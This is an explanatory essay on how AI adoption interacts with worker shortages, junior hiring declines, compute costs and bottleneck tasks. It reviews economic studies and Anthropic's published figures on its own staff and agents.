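A carrier in this position can find plenty of people to start the job, but few are willing to stay. It still has a reason to automate, because constant recruitment and training are expensive and should be counted in the cost of the shortage. Better pay or more nights at home might also reduce that cost, but such changes are less likely to ease a shortage of specialist doctors, who take over ten years to train.

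So far, driverless lorries are too few to affect how many drivers carriers need. At the start of 2026, Aurora planned to have more than 200 by the end of the year. Even if each did the work of three people, 200 lorries would replace about 600 of America's roughly three million lorry drivers, or 0.02%.

Driverless taxis use similar technology to driverless lorries. The American company Waymo was already carrying passengers in Phoenix without a driver in 2020, more than four years before Aurora's first driverless delivery. A car is lighter than a loaded lorry and can stop in a much shorter distance, so developers could make it safe enough sooner. They did not wait for a shortage of taxi drivers. In Europe, 13 of the 25 countries with data on surpluses had too many car, taxi and van drivers.

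## Do scarce workers gain when firms adopt AI?

It is not yet clear that AI makes scarce workers more valuable, as proponents of the scarcity argument usually say it will. Firms seldom use AI for nursing, welding or plumbing, so economists can test this mainly in software, customer service and office work. Experienced workers in those fields have done better than beginners since firms began using generative AI, but there is little evidence that AI has raised their pay or that employers had trouble finding them beforehand.

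### Easy tasks and expert tasks

Automation can raise or lower the pay of the workers who remain, depending on which of their tasks it takes over. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) assumes that everyone in an occupation must be able to do all the tasks that machines don't do. If a machine takes over the tasks that need the most training, less skilled people can enter the occupation and its pay falls. Phone navigation, for example, made it possible for less skilled people to drive cabs. If a machine takes over the easy tasks, the remaining work is harder on average, so fewer people qualify for it and its pay rises.

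In 1980, accounting clerks and inventory clerks both did a lot of routine work that computers later took over, but the two occupations then changed in opposite directions. The pay figures in the table are adjusted for inflation.

| | Accounting clerks | Stock and inventory clerks |
|---|---|---|
| What computers took over | Mostly easier tasks, such as basic bookkeeping | Mostly harder tasks, such as checking prices |
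| What people still did | Solving problems and making decisions | Counting, stocking and weighing goods |
| Hourly pay, 1980 to 2018 | $13.07 to $18.17 | $14.30 to $12.43 |
| American jobs, 1980 to 2018 | 1.62 million to 1.11 million | 0.54 million to 1.48 million |

Autor and Thompson tested the idea on 303 American occupations by comparing official descriptions of their tasks from 1977 and 2018. They measured expertise by the words in each description. A word such as "conduit", which few people encounter outside a particular trade, indicates that a task requires expertise. When an occupation's expertise rose by a tenth of a standard deviation over a decade, its pay rose by nearly 2% relative to other occupations and its employment fell by about 5%.

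Pay and employment moved in opposite directions, as the theory predicts, but changes in expertise explain only a small part of the differences in pay growth. The measure of expertise, which is based on the words in task descriptions, is also rough. Managers score low on it because their task descriptions contain vague phrases such as "improve efficiency".

Average pay can rise without anyone getting a raise. Suppose an office has five clerks earning $10 an hour and five earning $16. If the five lower-paid clerks leave, average pay rises from $13 to $16. Autor and Thompson's results suggest that average pay changed both because of new workers and because existing workers' pay changed, but the data were not precise enough to separate the two effects. Autor and Thompson also acknowledge that another possible reason for the fall in accounting jobs is that firms need only so much bookkeeping.

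If the theory is right, AI is unlikely to both end a shortage and raise the pay of the scarce workers. An AI scribe may make doctors more valuable, but it doesn't qualify anyone new to practise medicine. An AI system that let nurses diagnose patients would ease the shortage much more, but doctors would probably lose some of their extra pay.

### When AI spreads a skill

AI has already made one kind of expertise less scarce in customer service. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond's experiment, which Autor cites, covered more than 5,000 agents who answered technical questions from a software company's customers. The company gave agents an AI assistant at different times, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with agents who didn't have it yet. The assistant had learned from past conversations which replies worked well.

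In the published version, *Generative AI at Work* (2025), the average gain was 15%, and less experienced and less skilled agents gained the most. The best agents became only slightly faster, and their work got slightly worse. They already knew most of what the assistant could suggest, since much of it came from the conversations of agents like them. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond ask whether companies should pay workers whose conversations train such a system.

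Suppose an experienced agent solves three problems an hour and a novice solves two, so the experienced agent is worth 50% more to the company. If AI raises the novice to 2.7 problems an hour and does nothing for the experienced agent, the experienced agent is worth only 11% more.

The experiment measured productivity, not what agents could earn elsewhere, so it doesn't show that experienced agents lost pay. But its results are hard to reconcile with the claim that AI mainly benefits people with scarce skills. They also suggest that companies should want more novices, who are cheaper and now almost as good, yet in most of the recent data companies are hiring fewer of them.

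### Fewer jobs for beginners

The best-known evidence comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. In November 2025, Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported that employment of people aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 16% in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to the least exposed, after adjusting for changes that affected a whole firm. In August 2026 they switched to a simpler measure and reported a gap of 19%. By that measure the gap was 15% in July 2025, so it has widened by four points, not the three points found by subtracting 16% from 19%.

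Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of this age group fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the others. If the exposed occupations had kept pace, they would have employed 110 young people for every 100 in 2022. They employed 89, which is 19% fewer. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no comparable gap among experienced workers. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more, and the decline was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks.

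They do not claim that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for the education each occupation requires, and it is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys.

Raymond and Dillon's study of programmers, *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026), provides stronger evidence that AI is a cause. It followed 5,414 multinational firms that already stored their code on GitHub. GitHub began selling its AI coding assistant, Copilot, to large firms in January 2023. The date of each firm's next contract review had been set before the product existed. A review brings together the lawyers, security staff and buyers who have to approve new software, so it is a convenient time to add Copilot. Firms with early reviews therefore tended to adopt it sooner, for reasons unrelated to their hiring plans.

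Among firms that adopted Copilot because of a review, hiring of technical staff fell by 29% within a year, from about 55 people a quarter to 39. These firms had 8,000 employees on average, so the drop was too small to affect their total number of technical staff, and they didn't dismiss more people. Hiring of junior software engineers fell by roughly 40%, while hiring of experienced ones did not change. Reviews had no effect on technical hiring before Copilot went on sale, or on the hiring of accountants afterwards, which supports the result. Dillon works for Microsoft, which owns GitHub, but the finding doesn't obviously promote Copilot.

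A year after its review, a firm was 20 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than a firm still waiting for its review. In the German survey, trouble hiring raised the chance of adopting AI by one to about six percentage points. The firms and tools are too different for an exact comparison, but the timing of the review seems to have mattered at least as much as a shortage of staff. Under the decision rule, the review lowers the integration cost.

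AI can help novices most and still reduce the demand for them. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied people who already had the job, and a person had to send the AI assistant's replies. In a software firm, an experienced engineer can instead give the simple work directly to AI. And if each junior engineer writes twice as much code, the firm needs half as many of them unless it wants more software. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) includes both possibilities in its model of why firms that adopt AI need fewer junior workers.

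Raymond and Dillon found no clear fall in hiring for junior technical jobs that involve less coding, such as looking after computer systems. The share of junior technical recruits who went into coding-heavy jobs fell from 72% to an estimated 52%.

### Small firms in Denmark

In Denmark, too, firms that use AI have grown more slowly by hiring less. In *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026) combined an official survey of firms' technology with a register of every wage payment in the country. They estimated each firm's employment trend before 2023 and measured how far employment later departed from it. By late 2025, employment at firms that first used AI in 2023 had fallen 11% further below its earlier trend than at similar firms that reported no AI use.

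Firms with fewer than 100 full-time staff account for the whole gap. Larger adopters kept growing as before, although they moved some jobs out of the occupations most exposed to AI. Across all adopters, employment in exposed occupations ended up about 25% below trend, compared with 7% in other occupations. Wages did not change.

Bonin and colleagues do not claim AI caused the slowdown. About half of the adopters said AI had not yet been profitable, which makes it less likely that AI alone let them manage with so many fewer people. Some firms may also have tried AI to save money because they expected to stop growing.

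Some of these firms may have hired less because they could not find anyone, and turned to AI to cope. The decline was sharpest among young graduates, and in Germany the link between hiring trouble and AI was confined to firms looking for graduates. Flat wages do not rule out a shortage, since farm wages did not rise when the braceros left either. If there was a shortage, the missing jobs in Denmark would partly be unfilled vacancies, which would be much better for workers. The study has no data on vacancies to test this.

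### More senior staff, but little sign of higher pay

The best evidence that experienced workers gain comes from Chandar and Klein Teeselink's *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* (2026), which covers 41 countries and uses 1.25 billion job advertisements and 154 million employment records. They treated a company as an AI adopter if its advertisements mentioned work with generative AI, and compared the foreign branches of adopters with similar branches of other companies. A branch in Brazil may get AI because its head office abroad chose it, so local hiring conditions are less likely to explain the adoption.

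According to Business Standard's *AI adoption driving hiring, but mostly for senior-level roles* (2026), junior workers' share of the workforce at the adopters' branches fell by 1.9 percentage points over five years. The main reason was a 6.7% rise in senior employment, though junior employment also fell by 3%. Senior jobs also shifted towards the occupations most exposed to AI. One would expect these changes if AI complements experienced workers. However, a company that mentions AI in its job advertisements is recruiting for AI work, so some of the new senior staff may be there to install and run the technology.

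If demand for experienced workers is growing faster than supply, their pay should rise, according to Arrow and Capron's theory. In the American payroll data, the number of jobs has adjusted rather than pay. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, note that their figures exclude bonuses and company shares. These can make up much of a senior engineer's income, so the data could miss a real gain. In Denmark, collective agreements influence many people's wages, and two or three years may be too short for a change to show.

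Experienced workers may still benefit from more job offers and greater security. But in Autor and Thompson's theory, the workers who remain gain through higher pay, and the data on generative AI do not yet show that gain.

### Why total employment has hardly changed

*Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025) studies AI at American firms from 2010 to 2023 and finds that it had little effect on the total number of jobs. The paper distinguishes between AI that affects most of a job's tasks and AI that affects only a few. A customer service chatbot can do some of each task an agent does, so the company needs fewer agents. Software that files expense reports takes over one task and gives people more time for the rest of their work.

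When an occupation's average exposure to AI rose by one standard deviation, its share of the firm's workforce fell by about 14%. When the unevenness of that exposure across the occupation's tasks rose by one standard deviation, the share rose by about 8%. Firms that used AI also became more productive and hired more people of all kinds. Together, these effects left the most exposed occupations with a slightly larger share of total employment than they would otherwise have had.

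To allow for the possibility that firms aim AI at scarce workers, Hampole and colleagues also predicted each firm's use of AI from the firms it usually recruits from, since some of its hires will bring AI skills with them. The estimated effects became larger. This may be because demand is growing for the jobs that firms struggle to fill, which could hide part of the damage from AI in a simpler comparison. But better measurement of AI use could also explain the difference, so the result is only weak evidence that firms target scarce workers.

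Nearly all the AI in this study is older than ChatGPT. *AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior*, a more recent Federal Reserve note (Liu and Webber, 2026), found no fall in total job advertisements at the American firms or industries that had adopted more AI. NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* describes a survey of nearly 6,000 senior managers in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of their firms used AI, but its effects on employment had been small.

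These results conflict less with the fall in junior hiring than they seem to, because Liu and Webber counted all of a firm's advertisements together. A firm that replaced ten advertisements for junior programmers with ten for salespeople would show no change. Young people in exposed jobs are also a small part of the workforce, so they can do badly without much effect on total employment. In ADP's sample, total employment grew by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

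### Interest rates, over-hiring and remote work

The higher interest rates and earlier over-hiring that ended the boom in programming jobs could also explain some of the fall in junior hiring. Many firms had also moved to remote work, which makes it harder to train beginners. In Britain, where vacancies have nearly halved since 2022, employers also faced higher minimum wages and payroll taxes. In *Canaries in the column*, a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Schlicht found that online job advertisements fell by 15% in the British occupations most exposed to AI and by 6% in the least exposed. Advertisements fell even for jobs that AI barely touches, so AI cannot explain the whole 15% fall. It may not explain all of the difference between the two groups either, because the industries most exposed to AI also changed most with remote work.

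The American payroll study addresses some of these objections. The gap for young workers remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues exclude technology firms and computing jobs, or adjust for remote work and an occupation's sensitivity to interest rates. It has also kept growing long after interest rates peaked. But some of the gap emerged before ChatGPT, and estimates that adjust for each firm's overall hiring now depend more on the method.

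Raymond and Dillon's comparison is more convincing because firms with early and late contract reviews faced the same interest rates. They found that AI was not the main reason for the slump in technical hiring. Monthly hiring also fell at firms that never adopted Copilot, from 2.7% of the workforce in January 2022 to 1.8% in December 2024. Raymond and Dillon attribute at least half of the fall in technical hiring since 2022 to this wider contraction. In Denmark, the industries most exposed to AI also lost jobs, but Bonin and colleagues could link only about a quarter of that pattern to firms' adoption of AI.

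### Scarce, or only harder to automate?

Part of experienced workers' advantage would appear in any slowdown that firms manage by hiring less, so scarcity may not explain all of it. Suppose a company has 100 staff over 40, of whom 5 leave each year, and 20 staff under 26, of whom 10 leave or turn 26. It normally replaces them all with people in the same age group. If it replaces only half, it ends the year with 25% fewer young staff and 2.5% fewer older ones. The older staff are safer because they already have jobs, whether or not they would be hard to replace.

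This cannot explain everything, because Raymond and Dillon counted new recruits and still found that only junior hiring fell. But their other results do not suggest that experienced engineers were scarce. Employers who cannot find enough people usually lower their requirements, but new recruits to senior software jobs had about 1.3 more years of experience than before and were more likely to hold a master's degree or doctorate. Firms also recruited about 13% fewer experienced software engineers from outside, while filling as many of these jobs internally as before. Technical job advertisements stayed up no longer than they had before Copilot.

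Differences in the work explain the pattern better. Junior software engineers write a lot of code to other people's specifications, which AI does well and an experienced colleague can check. Experienced engineers decide what to build and know why the firm's systems work as they do. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar division outside software. Young people lost ground in occupations that rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, while employment of experienced workers grew in occupations that rely on knowledge gained through practice. Skills that take years to learn on the job tend to be both scarce and hard to automate, so both explanations often apply to the same workers. The explanations differ for workers such as office clerks. Many European countries have more clerks than they need, yet experienced workers in exposed American occupations, which include clerical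 ones, have so far kept their jobs about as well as other workers.

AI could still make experienced workers scarce. Today's senior engineers learned the trade in the kind of junior jobs firms are now cutting, and a firm that trains beginners risks losing them to a competitor once they become useful. If too few firms train beginners, employers could face a shortage of experienced engineers in the 2030s, unless AI can do their work too by then.

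## Where will more capable AI be used first?

So far, firms have mostly used AI where it was easy to install and its work was easy to check. Firms may use more capable AI elsewhere. AI agents, which are programs that carry out long series of steps on their own, can do some of the work of fitting AI into a firm, but they use far more computing power than a chatbot that answers one question. As AI makes some work cheap, the work that still needs people becomes more valuable. These changes favour different tasks, so any prediction depends on which change matters most.

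### When AI does its own integration work

An agent can write the software that connects an AI model to a hospital's records, test it, and fix it when the records change. Suppose that agents cut the hypothetical hospital's integration costs by 90% and that nurses are now easy to hire.

| | Billing queries | Nurses' notes |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of work a year | 100,000 | 60,000 |
| Saving per hour without a shortage | $18 | $33 |
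| Yearly gain at the old integration cost | $1.5m | $1.08m |
| Yearly gain at a tenth of that cost | $1.77m | $1.89m |

Before integration costs fall, automating nurses' notes gains more than automating billing only if nurses are scarce. Once both integration costs have fallen by 70%, automating the notes gains more even without a shortage, because a nurse's hour is worth more than a clerk's.

The hospital also has less reason to start with the easy project. If the installation time falls in proportion, billing takes about nine days instead of three months and the notes about four weeks instead of nine months, so starting with either one delays the other only briefly. The hospital's choice therefore depends more on the value of the hours saved.

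Shortages still matter for firms that are close to breaking even, but these are now much smaller firms. The hospital with 20,000 hours of notes a year needed a shortage cost of $12 an hour to justify the system. With cheap integration, it would gain $570,000 a year without any shortage, while a clinic with 2,000 hours of notes would need the $12 shortage cost. Bedside care would still not be worth automating for any of them, because the robot costs more per hour than a nurse no matter how cheap it is to install.

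This prediction depends on how much of the integration cost is technical. Agents can write software, but the hospital still has to approve the system, retrain its staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes. Suppose these steps make up $0.6 million of the $0.9 million integration cost for the notes and $0.1 million of the $0.3 million for billing, and agents cut the rest to a tenth. Without a shortage, the hospital gains $1.68 million from automating billing and $1.35 million from automating the notes, so billing still comes first.

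Evidence suggests that much of the work of adopting AI is non-technical. Some software has become easier to make. For example, a former airport operations manager used AI to build a vehicle-tracking program, according to Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026). But Anthropic found in the same 58-company study that the most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganising roles and workplaces. AI companies also seem to expect adoption to be difficult. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) found rapid growth in sales and marketing roles. They also took the search for "forward deployed engineers", who work inside customers' firms, as a hint that installing AI there is hard.

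If agents make integration cheap, small firms should start to catch up with large ones, and AI should spread into well-paid work that relies on data scattered across a firm. This prediction will be wrong if agents become much better at technical work but business use stays concentrated in the same few tasks. Business use was becoming more concentrated up to early 2026, but many of the agents in use then were less capable than today's.

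### When computing power is scarce

Under the decision rule, a firm can buy as much AI as it wants at a fixed price. If computing power is too scarce to meet demand, where AI is used first depends on how much money each unit of computing power saves. In this invented example, the saving is the value of an hour of work before subtracting the cost of computing.

| Work | Saving per hour | Units of computing per hour of work | Saving per unit |
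|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse advice line | $60 | 2 | $30 |
| Software | $80 | 4 | $20 |
| Surgical planning | $150 | 15 | $10 |

With 1,000 units of computing, AI could do 500 hours of work on the advice line and save $30,000. The same amount would save $20,000 on software and $10,000 on surgical planning. Surgical planning comes last because it takes so much computing, even though the surgeon is the scarcest worker here and the one whose time is worth most. For surgical planning to compete with the advice line, a worse shortage of surgeons would have to raise the value of an hour of it by $300, to $450.

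In a market, the price of computing produces the same order. At $25 a unit, only the advice line is worth automating. Software becomes worth automating when the price falls below $20, and surgical planning when it falls below $10. The amount of work also matters, because once AI answers every call to the advice line, any spare computing goes to software.

Scarce computing favours work that AI can do with little of it. This does not always keep AI out of jobs with worker shortages, since nurses are also scarce, but a shortage has to be very severe to outweigh a large difference in the computing required.

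Computing costs were too low to matter much in 2025, when Appel and colleagues found that higher prices reduced use only weakly. Agents that work for hours could make computing a much larger part of the cost. But *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies can finance computing capacity on a world market and build it in a year or two. Training more surgeons takes much longer, so a computing shortage would probably not delay the automation of surgical planning for as long.

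Researchers could test this prediction by watching what firms do when the price of computing rises. Firms should first cut back on using AI for tasks that need a lot of computing for each dollar saved. If they cut back equally on all tasks, or keep the long tasks and drop the short ones, the price of computing does not decide where they use AI.

### Work that holds up everything else

Suppose an insurer spends 50 hours drafting each new policy and 50 hours on legal approval, which can't start until the draft is finished. If AI makes drafting ten times as fast, the total falls from 100 hours to 55. Even if drafting took no time, each policy would still take 50 hours. Legal approval is a bottleneck task, meaning it limits total output no matter how much of the other tasks gets done.

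Before AI, halving the approval time would have shortened the whole process by 25%. Once AI speeds up drafting, the same cut in approval time shortens the process by 45%. This gives the insurer a much stronger reason to automate approval or hire more lawyers, even though nobody has left the legal department. In the decision rule, automating drafting has raised the shortage cost of a lawyer's hour.

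In this new form of the scarcity argument, AI may not be used in the jobs that are hard to fill today, but it can make other work scarce and then be used there, as long as it is able to do that work. If the law requires a human lawyer to sign, the insurer will have a costly shortage that no machine can relieve, as lettuce growers did after the braceros left.

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied the idea to whole economies in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). When productivity grows fast in one sector, as it did in farming, its products become cheaper, and people spend a smaller share of their income on them and a larger share on sectors where productivity grows slowly. Growth eventually depends on the work that is essential and hard to improve, and automating more of the other work adds less and less.

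*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) examines bottlenecks within a single job. The title refers to an economic theory of work in which one weak part can spoil the whole. The theory is named after the rubber seal, or O-ring, whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. The paper's model multiplies together the quality of each task in a job and assumes that a worker has a fixed amount of time to divide among the tasks.

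A program can be worth using even if it does a task worse than a person, because it frees the person's time for other tasks. Suppose a manager spends half of each day on scheduling and half on negotiating. The quality of each task equals the share of the day spent on it, and the overall result is the product of the two qualities, so the manager achieves 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If a program does the scheduling at a quality of 0.4, the manager can negotiate all day at a quality of 1, and the result rises to 0.4 × 1 = 0.4.

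For the same reason, the firm is less likely to automate the manager's remaining task, negotiation. A program that negotiates at 0.8 is better than the manager used to be, but worse than the manager is now. Using both programs would lower the result to 0.32, so the firm would do so only if saving the manager's salary was worth the loss of quality.

A bottleneck therefore makes improving the last human task more valuable, but it also makes the person doing that task harder for a machine to outperform. Gans and Goldfarb find that pay can rise when a firm automates part of a job, and that firms may have to automate several tasks together even when the machines improve gradually. They conclude that measures of average exposure overstate how many people AI will displace in jobs like this, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *O-Ring Automation* (2026).

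Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has similarly said that when AI does 90% of a job, the remaining 10% "kind of expands to be 100% of what people do" (Fortune, 2026). A month later he suggested that lasting job losses might be inherent to the technology. Both could be true at different times, since the last 10% protects workers only until a machine can do that too.

If bottlenecks determine what firms automate, firms should put more effort into automating whatever slows them down after they adopt AI, and the people who do that work should become harder to hire or better paid. So far, experienced workers' pay has not clearly risen. If it stays flat for years while AI multiplies the output of the work around theirs, either their work was never the bottleneck or firms have found cheap ways to do without it.

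### Work that nobody bothers to automate

Bottlenecks matter more if AI can eventually do everything. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI) can do all economically valuable work with computing power, and that computing power keeps growing. Work is a bottleneck in this model if, whenever output grows without limit, either the amount of that work or the value of a little more of it must also grow without limit. Restrepo calls all other work supplementary.

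As computing power grows, the economy automates all bottleneck work, which in Restrepo's examples includes reducing existential risks (Fortune, 2026). It may leave some supplementary work entirely to people, even though AI could do it too, because the computing power is worth more elsewhere. The jobs left to people are then the ones that matter least for growth, whether or not employers find them hard to fill.

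Whether nursing would stay human depends on how much care people want as they get richer. If they would pay more and more for a little extra care, nursing is a bottleneck, and computing power will be used to automate it. If they eventually have as much care as they want, nursing may be supplementary work that could be left to people.

Pay in this economy depends on how much computing it would take to replace a person. If a unit of computing can earn $10 elsewhere, and replacing an hour of work takes 2 units on the nurse advice line and 15 units in surgical planning, hourly wages move towards $20 and $150. The surgeon still earns more than the nurse, but now because surgical planning takes more computing rather than because surgeons are rare. Total wages approach zero as a share of income because computing produces so much more than people do.

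Other economists dispute which bottlenecks would last. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the real limit is the cost of having people verify AI's work, so people would remain essential for setting goals, checking results and taking legal responsibility. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) adds physical bottlenecks to Restrepo's model. Human work can then last because a physical task can be automated but would take too much of the available computing or, even with unlimited computing, because no machine can do some essential physical task.

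The three accounts disagree mostly about what AI will eventually be able to do. If AI can check other AI reliably and robots become good at physical work, Restrepo's result follows from the model. If just one of these fails, the work that still needs people will become a bottleneck, and the people who do it will be scarce for a long time. Restrepo's prediction is about the distant future and is little guide to the next few years, but it would look doubtful if people kept doing essential work long after AI could do it more cheaply.

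### Will AI companies automate their own research first?

AI research is a special case because it might speed up everything else. Many people in the industry expect AI's largest effects to come through research. Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes five ways AI could benefit humanity, and three of them are largely about research, in biology, neuroscience and economics.

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that research has accounted for only about a fifth of past growth in labour productivity. They also think research is harder to automate than it looks, because researchers have to plan over long periods, handle many kinds of information and keep track of a large project. They argue that AI able to do the whole job could also do most other jobs, which are worth far more in total.

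A rough calculation with invented numbers shows why. If AI did half the work of 2,000 researchers who cost $300 an hour, it would save about $0.6 billion a year. If it did 1% of the work of 100 million office workers who cost $40 an hour, it would save about $80 billion.

But firms won't necessarily use AI first where it creates the most value. An AI company's own research has very low integration costs, as programming does, and its researchers' hours are expensive. The researchers can also use a new model before anyone else can buy it. The decision rule therefore predicts that AI companies will automate their own research early, even if Erdil and Barnett are right about where AI creates the most value.

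The comparison of $0.6 billion with $80 billion would be misleading if automated research quickly led to much better AI, because that would raise the savings everywhere. Korinek and colleagues estimate that automated research adds little by 2030. In their most extreme scenario, the economy spends about 32% more on research than it would without AI. Ideas become harder to find as people discover the easy ones, so this extra research would raise the stock of ideas by only about 10% in the long run (1.32^0.35 ≈ 1.10). Most of that gain takes decades to arrive, and the stock of ideas is only 0.6% higher by 2030.

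Korinek and colleagues say that their estimate is probably too low. Their model takes improvements in AI as given, so it leaves out the possibility that research makes AI itself better at automating work, which is what people who expect a rapid acceleration have in mind. The small estimate therefore applies to ordinary research and does not show what would happen if AI improved AI.

Erdil and Barnett's view would be hard to defend if productivity grew much faster while ordinary firms were still automating little of their work, because research would then be the most likely cause. If AI did most of the work in AI companies for several years and their models improved no faster than before, the opposite view would be hard to defend.

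### What happened at Anthropic

Anthropic is one of the few AI companies to have published detailed figures on its own staff. In its research organisation, interactive agents worked 19 hours for every hour employees worked in August 2026, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of Wilmers and colleagues' report. That is about three times the ratio for the whole company, which is what we would expect if AI companies automate their own research early.

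An hour of an agent's time is not equal to an hour of a person's, because five agents running for an hour count as five hours, whatever they achieve. Wilmers and colleagues also looked at output, and report that the average engineer was making 5.1 times as many commits (saved batches of changes to code) as in December 2025. The 192 engineers who took up agents went on to add much more code than the 74 who had not. Code written by agents was no more likely to need deleting or reversing than code written by people. But the engineers were not picked at random, and more code does not necessarily mean better research.

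At Anthropic, beginners' share of new technical staff fell from 27% in early 2025 to 9% in 2026, and their share of all technical staff fell from 21% to 14%. These shares hardly changed in the non-technical departments. About a third of managers in machine learning and a fifth of those in software engineering said in April 2026 that they had hired fewer people because of AI. But the company had tripled in size within a year, and Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) points out that it was still hiring more technical staff than before.

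The heavy use of AI in research fits both the scarcity argument and the cost argument, because experienced AI researchers are hard to find. The fall in junior hiring fits only the cost argument. The teams that used Claude most were the first to talk about needing fewer beginners, in January 2026.

Anthropic's staff also provide the clearest example so far of a bottleneck that AI created. In interactive sessions, agents spent about 80% of the time waiting for a person to respond. In a one-hour session, that would mean 12 minutes of work and 48 minutes of waiting. Doubling the AI model's speed would shorten the session to 54 minutes, so the agent could finish 11% more sessions in a day. If people responded twice as fast instead, the session would take 36 minutes and the agent could finish 67% more.

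Employees have responded by trying to automate the bottleneck. They build tools that monitor agents, write instructions for them, and have agents review each other's plans. The share of such work in a sample of chat summaries rose from 10% to 22%. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the median employee also spends 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier. Other companies have the same problem on a smaller scale. Huxiu describes employees who take seconds to send colleagues seven pages of instructions written by Claude, which the colleagues then need more than ten minutes to understand.

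However, an idle agent is not necessarily a loss. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) notes that the report does not discuss whether keeping agents busy is important to the business. A waiting agent uses little computing power, while an employee who answers every agent immediately may make worse decisions. The 80% would matter much more if the waiting delayed something valuable.

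Outside researchers also questioned the motives and framing of Anthropic's report, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring; Experts Question the Report* (2026), which summarises a Guardian article. At the time, Anthropic was expected to list on the stock market soon, and a report that shows its own product multiplying output could help it attract investors. Anthropic is also unusual because it is growing rapidly. A firm that is tripling in size can change who it hires within a year, whereas most firms change mainly as people leave.

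If AI companies are ahead in using AI because their integration costs are low, other firms with tidy code and expensive staff, such as software companies and trading firms, should be the next to use it in the same way. If those firms get the same models but do not use them this way, the AI companies' lead probably has a cause specific to Anthropic.

### Three scenarios for 2030

In a study published through the Anthropic Institute, Korinek and colleagues work out what different rates of AI progress would mean for American workers, but they do not say how likely each scenario is. By their measure, AI could affect about 14% of work in mid-2026, and people used it for about 10% of that work, or about 1.4% of all work.

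| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| All work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Share of AI-assisted work that AI does alone | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| Economic output compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32% |

The model assumes that AI affects only cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs), which employ 62% of American workers. It excludes construction, transport, care assistance and other mostly physical work, and assumes no rapid progress in robotics. Nurses, doctors and programmers all count as cognitive workers, so the model cannot show which of them AI reaches first.

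Even so, it shows how AI can create worker shortages in jobs that AI cannot do. As AI makes office work cheaper, people become richer and want more building work, repairs and care, which still take as many hours as before. In the extreme scenario, pay in these other occupations is 34% higher in 2030 than it would have been without AI, while pay in cognitive occupations is 11.5% lower. A laid-off analyst cannot quickly become an electrician, so nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed, and employers would still be short of electricians.

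This extra scarcity would do little to bring in robots. Paying workers 34% more makes a robot as attractive as cutting its price by 25% would. Anthropic earlier estimated that a 20% price cut would make robots competitive for only about 0.8% of working time.

The model assumes that people do not readily substitute one kind of work for another when prices change. When AI makes a task cheaper, customers want somewhat more of it, and in the model this extra demand uses up half of the labour saved. *GATE* (2025), another model of AI automation, also uses a single fixed number for how well human and AI work can replace each other. According to its documentation, the real relationship is likely to be much richer and to change over time, and rules could stop firms from automating the work of lawyers and judges. A model with a single number can show that bottlenecks will appear, but not which occupations,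 such as lawyers or electricians, will be the bottlenecks.

It is not yet clear from labour market data which scenario is closest. Peter McCrory, an economist at Anthropic who co-wrote the study, saw no significant effect on American employment by mid-2026. That fits both the modest scenario and the early part of the extreme one, since the scenarios differ little until after 2027. Anton Korinek expects to learn "in the next year or two" how fast AI's abilities and use are growing, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), though other economic shocks could hide the early signs.

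Relative pay would be a better test of the mechanism than total employment. If people use AI for 10% or more of all work, and electricians and care assistants still don't get larger raises than office workers, then AI is not making physical work scarce in the way the model predicts. Better robots could be the reason, in which case the assumption that AI affects only cognitive work would also be wrong.
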